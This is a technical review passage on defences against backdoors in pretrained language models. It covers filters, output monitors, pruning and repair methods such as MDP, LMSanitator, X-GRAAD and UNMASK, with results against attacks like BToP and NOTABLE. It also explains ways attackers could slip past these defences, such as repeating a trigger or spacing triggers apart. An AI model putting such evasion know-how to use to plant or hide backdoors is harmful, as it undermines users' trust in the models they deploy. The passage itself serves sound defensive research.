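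The table covers classifiers with continuous prompts, which consist of trained vectors. With discrete prompts, which consist of ordinary words, MDP missed up to 37.9 per cent of triggered texts and about 21 per cent on average, compared with an average of about 5 per cent for continuous prompts. Its developers suggest that trained vectors can be adjusted more freely to make the clean outputs stable. The reference points matter even more. When the developers did without them and measured only how much the classifier's confidence in its answer varied, the share of triggered SST-2 texts that MDP missed rose from 4.8 to 55.5 per cent for one attack and from zero to 73.3 per cent for another.

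A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also a heavy burden for a busy service. If one text in 1,000 contains a trigger and the filter catches 95 per cent of them, then out of every 100,000 texts it will flag about 95 triggered ones and 5,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged texts would be attacks.

#### The attacker's trade-off

MDP's developers also prove that an attacker can't make a trigger both very strong and hard to detect, at least in a simplified setting. Let *κ⁺* be the lowest probability of the attacker's class when the model hides some word other than the trigger, and *κ⁻* the highest when it hides the trigger itself. For a text of *n* tokens and a detection threshold *γ*, the attack can escape only if

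$$|h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-)| \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma$$

where *h*(*p*) is the divergence between the model's output and a single reference example. A strong trigger makes *κ⁺* large, which increases the left side and makes it harder to escape.

For example, suppose the reference example has a 0.1 probability of being in the attacker's class, *κ⁺* is 0.95 and *κ⁻* is 0.2. With logarithms to base 2, the left side is about 2.8. In a text of 20 tokens, the attack escapes detection only if the threshold is at least 0.61. In a text of 200 tokens, it can escape at a threshold of 0.20. The guarantee weakens as texts get longer because hiding one token at a time hides the trigger in a smaller share of trials. The texts in MDP's experiments averaged only 10 to 24 words, depending on the dataset.

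The theorem assumes two classes, a vocabulary of two words, one reference example and a one-token trigger. It also assumes that hiding the trigger always restores the right answer. It uses the change in distance directly, whereas the actual filter compares rankings.

The assumption of a single trigger token is the easiest for an attacker to break. If each token has a 20 per cent chance of being hidden, as MDP's settings imply, the filter hides a single trigger in about 10 of its 50 trials. If the text contains three copies, the filter hides all of them at once in an average of 0.4 trials, and for about two in three such texts it never does. If one remaining copy is enough to keep the backdoor active, the text may look stable.

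In all five attacks tested, the attacker knew the target task and had its full training set. The developers didn't test NOTABLE, and they left BToP to future work because they assumed its attacker must know the user's template. MDP should respond to BToP, since hiding the trigger means the mask vector is no longer fixed, which changes the probabilities of all the words. But how often it would catch BToP in practice is unknown.

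### Comparing outputs with known target vectors

LMSanitator includes a monitor for users who decide to keep a flagged model. Once LMSanitator has found the attacker's target vectors, the monitor compares every output of the running classifier with them, using only the sign of each number. If the target vector is (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) and the output is (0.8, −0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1), four of the five signs match. The monitor raises an alarm if more than 80 per cent of the signs match.

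It then tries to remove the trigger so that the classifier can still process the text. It deletes every occurrence of one word, runs the remaining text through the model, and repeats this for each word in turn until the alarm clears. If deleting a single word doesn't clear the alarm, it tries pairs of neighbouring words, then longer sequences up to a set limit. A clean text needs no extra runs of the model, while a 100-word text with a one-word trigger needs at most 100. If an attacker puts two different triggers far apart in a long text, deleting one short sequence can't remove both. The operator should reject any text for which the alarm never clears.

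#### How likely is a false alarm?

In a model whose output has 768 numbers, the 80 per cent threshold means that an alarm requires at least 615 matches. Wei and colleagues first assume that each sign in a clean output matches the target with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A clean output would then have 384 matches on average, with a standard deviation of √(768 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 13.9. The 615 matches needed for an alarm are nearly 17 standard deviations above the average, and Wei and colleagues calculate the probability of an alarm as about 10⁻⁶⁶.

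They also consider an attacker who knows which signs are common in clean outputs and designs the target vector to match. They estimate that this could raise the probability of each match to at most 0.75. At 0.75, the expected number of matches is 576, and the probability of a false alarm is about 1 in 1,900.

Both estimates assume that the signs are independent, but the numbers in a model's output usually vary together. As an extreme example, suppose the 768 signs form 16 groups of 48, and all the signs in a group always match or mismatch together. An alarm then requires only 13 matching groups. Even if each group has only a 0.5 probability of matching, this happens in 697 of 65,536 cases, or about 1 per cent. Monitoring several target vectors adds further chances for a false alarm.

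Counting alarms on real clean texts therefore gives better evidence than either calculation. Wei and colleagues found no false alarms in the four classifiers they examined in detail, and the classifiers' accuracy on clean texts fell by less than 0.1 points on average. Users can easily run the same check on their own texts.

#### Results before and after

Wei and colleagues ran the monitor on the soft-prompt classifiers they had used to test the attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

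| Attack and tuning method | Before | After | Tests that ended below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, P-tuning | 76.3 to 100 | 0 to 26.7 | 22 of 24 |
| POR, P-tuning v2 | 18.8 to 100 | 0 to 23.6 | 15 of 24 |
| NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | 11.1 to 100 | 0.2 to 37.1 | 3 of 24 |

The defence was weak against BToP only with RoBERTa-large on the Enron emails, where the attack's success rate fell only from 76.3 to 26.7 per cent. BToP had also worked least well in this test before the defence was applied. A likely reason is that the trigger didn't always bring the mask vector close to its target. Some outputs could then match too few signs to raise an alarm but still produce the wrong answer.

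The results are also a best case, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any target vectors that their search had missed. They argue that this is fair because an attacker doesn't know which vectors the defender has found, but an attacker can try each trigger and see which ones work. The search found 94.8 per cent of the planted vectors, so if the misses were spread evenly, about 27 per cent of models with six triggers would have at least one that the monitor couldn't recognise. The search actually found every vector in most types of model, so the risk is concentrated in the others.

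The monitor needs frozen weights because training all the weights can move triggered outputs away from the target vectors found in the original download. A user who has trained all the weights could first run each text through an untouched copy of the download. Wei and colleagues considered using two models this way for prompt-tuned classifiers but preferred to monitor the classifier directly, because the extra copy doubles the computation for every text.

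NOTABLE is harder for the monitor to detect because it has no fixed target vector, and its triggered outputs may not match any single pattern of signs closely enough. There appears to be no published test of this.

### Scoring words by attention and gradient

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, present a filter called X-GRAAD that doesn't need to know the target vectors. It gives each token a score based on two signs that the token is dominating the classifier's answer:

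- **Attention.** In each layer, every position draws on the others to different degrees, and these attention weights add up to 1. X-GRAAD averages them over all layers and adds up how much attention each token receives. The average total is always 1, and the token's attention score is the amount by which it exceeds this.
- **Gradient.** X-GRAAD measures how strongly a small change in the token's embedding would affect the score of the predicted class, and divides this by the average for the text.

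The token's overall score is the product of the two. A trigger that receives 4 units of attention and has five times the average gradient gets a score of (4 − 1) × 5 = 15. An ordinary word with 1.2 units of attention and 1.1 times the average gradient gets (1.2 − 1) × 1.1 = 0.22.

If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold set on clean examples, X-GRAAD misspells the suspicious word by inserting or replacing one or two characters. It might turn "cf" into "cxf" so that the trigger no longer activates the backdoor. Misspelling a harmless word does less damage than deleting it, but a strongly worded clean review could still exceed the threshold if a word like "terrible" legitimately dominates the model's prediction.

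The method needs a small set of clean texts and full access to the weights, but no further training. Das and colleagues report that it reduced attack success significantly more than existing defences did. They tested BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT with three attacks that tie triggers to a known class, none of them a backdoor at [MASK]. The triggers were also short, and a trigger that is a whole sentence might spread its influence over many words.

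### Pruning attention heads

Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. Some repair methods remove the heads that the model hardly uses on clean texts, on the assumption that a backdoor depends on them. Removing them should then weaken the backdoor with little effect on the model's performance on clean texts.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways to choose which attention heads to remove. In the gradient-based version, the user fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data and measures how strongly the loss depends on each head. The user then removes the least important heads a few at a time until accuracy on held-out examples drops below 85 per cent, and restores the last few removed. The user then removes the same heads from the model as originally downloaded and fine-tunes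 what remains.

PURE, an earlier method, prunes heads whose attention from the [CLS] token varies little between clean texts. It also normalises attention, evening out the weights so that no single token, such as a trigger, can dominate. It then fine-tunes the model on clean data.

Chapagain and colleagues compared these methods on SST-2, using sentence structure or writing style as the trigger. The table gives the percentage of negative reviews with a trigger that the classifier labeled positive.

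| Repair | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| PURE | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 28.1 |

Pruning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but hardly better than raising the learning rate. The best pruning method was ahead of the higher learning rate by 1.6 points for sentence structure and 0.1 for style, while results at the higher learning rate varied by nearly 4 points between runs. Clean accuracy was between 91 and 93 per cent for all the methods in the table.

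It is also unclear how much of the backdoor remained after pruning. Shen, Jiang and colleagues found that rewriting a review can mislead even an unpoisoned classifier. Chapagain and colleagues report no unpoisoned control, so some of the remaining errors may not have been caused by the backdoor.

PURE is described as a pruning defence that works without clean data, but its experiments used 60,570 labelled training examples and another 872 to check accuracy, far more than a few-shot user has. The experiments didn't include any backdoor at [MASK]. Because PURE's choice of heads depends on [CLS], it might keep heads that carry a trigger's effect to the mask vector.

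### Repairs that leave the original weights alone

PromptFix (2024) adds two sets of soft prompt vectors to the model and trains them against each other. One set learns to imitate an unknown trigger, and the other learns to cancel the first set's effect while keeping the answers to clean texts correct. The method needs only a few labelled examples and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. But it can learn to cancel only a trigger that the first set can imitate, and searches for BToP's target vectors often fail on a given attempt. PromptFix appears to have no published results on BToP or NOTABLE.

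Kim and colleagues developed Obliviate, a defence for users who adapt a model with adapters, LoRA or prefix-tuning. During training, it strengthens the added layers so that what they learn from clean data has more influence on the output. It also penalises unusually high attention to individual tokens, to limit a trigger's effect. It needs no data beyond the clean task data used for the adaptation. Kim and colleagues report that it greatly reduces the success of attacks such as NeuBA and POR, but they didn't test it against BToP or NOTABLE. The poisoned weights remain in the model, so a user would have to apply the defence again for every new task.

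### UNMASK for masked diffusion models

Wang and colleagues developed UNMASK for masked diffusion language models. It combines a filter with a repair that uses the trigger the filter finds.

The filter scores every token in a prompt on two properties. To measure its influence, UNMASK hides the token and checks how much the model's predictions for the answer change, averaging over the five positions that change most. To measure its independence from the context, it compares the probability *m* that the model gives the token when the whole prompt is hidden with the probability *c* when only that token is hidden:

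$$\text{independence} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.001 without context. The word's independence score is 0.005 if the rest of the prompt raises this probability to 0.2, and 0.99 if the rest lowers it to 0.00001. Multiplying influence by independence separates triggers from important words that fit the prompt and from odd words that have little effect.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 poisoned models, using ShadowMask and BadDLM. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of clean prompts, it caught 99.3 per cent of triggered ones and nearly always identified the right token. The best of seven adapted older filters caught 54.8 per cent. At the same false-alarm rate, ONION caught 12 to 59 per cent, depending on the attack and model, and MDP never caught more than 49 per cent. MDP's strong results on few-shot classifiers therefore did not carry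 over to models that write whole answers.

UNMASK also caught every prompt in tests that used common words such as "please" as triggers. When Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor to avoid large changes in the model's first predictions, the attack's success rate fell from 82 to 6 per cent.

To repair a model, UNMASK makes two copies of it. One stays frozen and receives clean prompts. The other receives the same prompts with and without the trigger, and learns to match the frozen copy's predictions in both cases, so the training needs no correct answers. Training on 512 prompts cut average attack success to 1 per cent. It barely changed the average quality of answers to clean prompts, which another AI model rated at 3.57 out of 5 before and 3.56 after. The largest drop was from 3.76 to 3.38.

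This repair works only on triggers that the filter has already found, so someone normally has to use a trigger before it can be removed. A BToP model has six triggers, and removing one may leave the others working. BERT can predict a word at any position, so a user could calculate both of UNMASK's scores for a classifier that answers at [MASK]. Nobody appears to have tested this on BToP or NOTABLE.

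### When to filter, repair or discard

Discarding a suspect model is usually the easiest choice. The official weights of BERT and RoBERTa are free, and a user can usually get whatever a poisoned copy offers by training a trusted copy further. A user who switches because of a false alarm loses some time and perhaps a little accuracy, so proof of a backdoor isn't necessary before switching.

Filtering makes sense if the model's abilities are hard to replace, or while the operator builds a replacement. For a suspected BToP backdoor, the best-supported arrangement is to freeze the weights, search thoroughly for target vectors and monitor the output at [MASK]. The operator can send flagged texts to a person, or to a simpler classifier built from trusted weights, instead of relying on automatic trigger removal. For a suspected NOTABLE backdoor, no filter has good published results on long or messy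 texts, which is a strong reason to discard the model.

Repair is most promising when the user knows the trigger, because they can add it to clean examples and train the model to still give the right answers. They should then compare the repaired classifier with an unpoisoned control, using new texts and every other trigger they suspect. A low success rate for the known trigger shows only that it has stopped working, so the user should keep filtering inputs for others. If outsiders can write the inputs and a wrong answer could do serious harm, the user should discard the model even if the repair seems to have worked.
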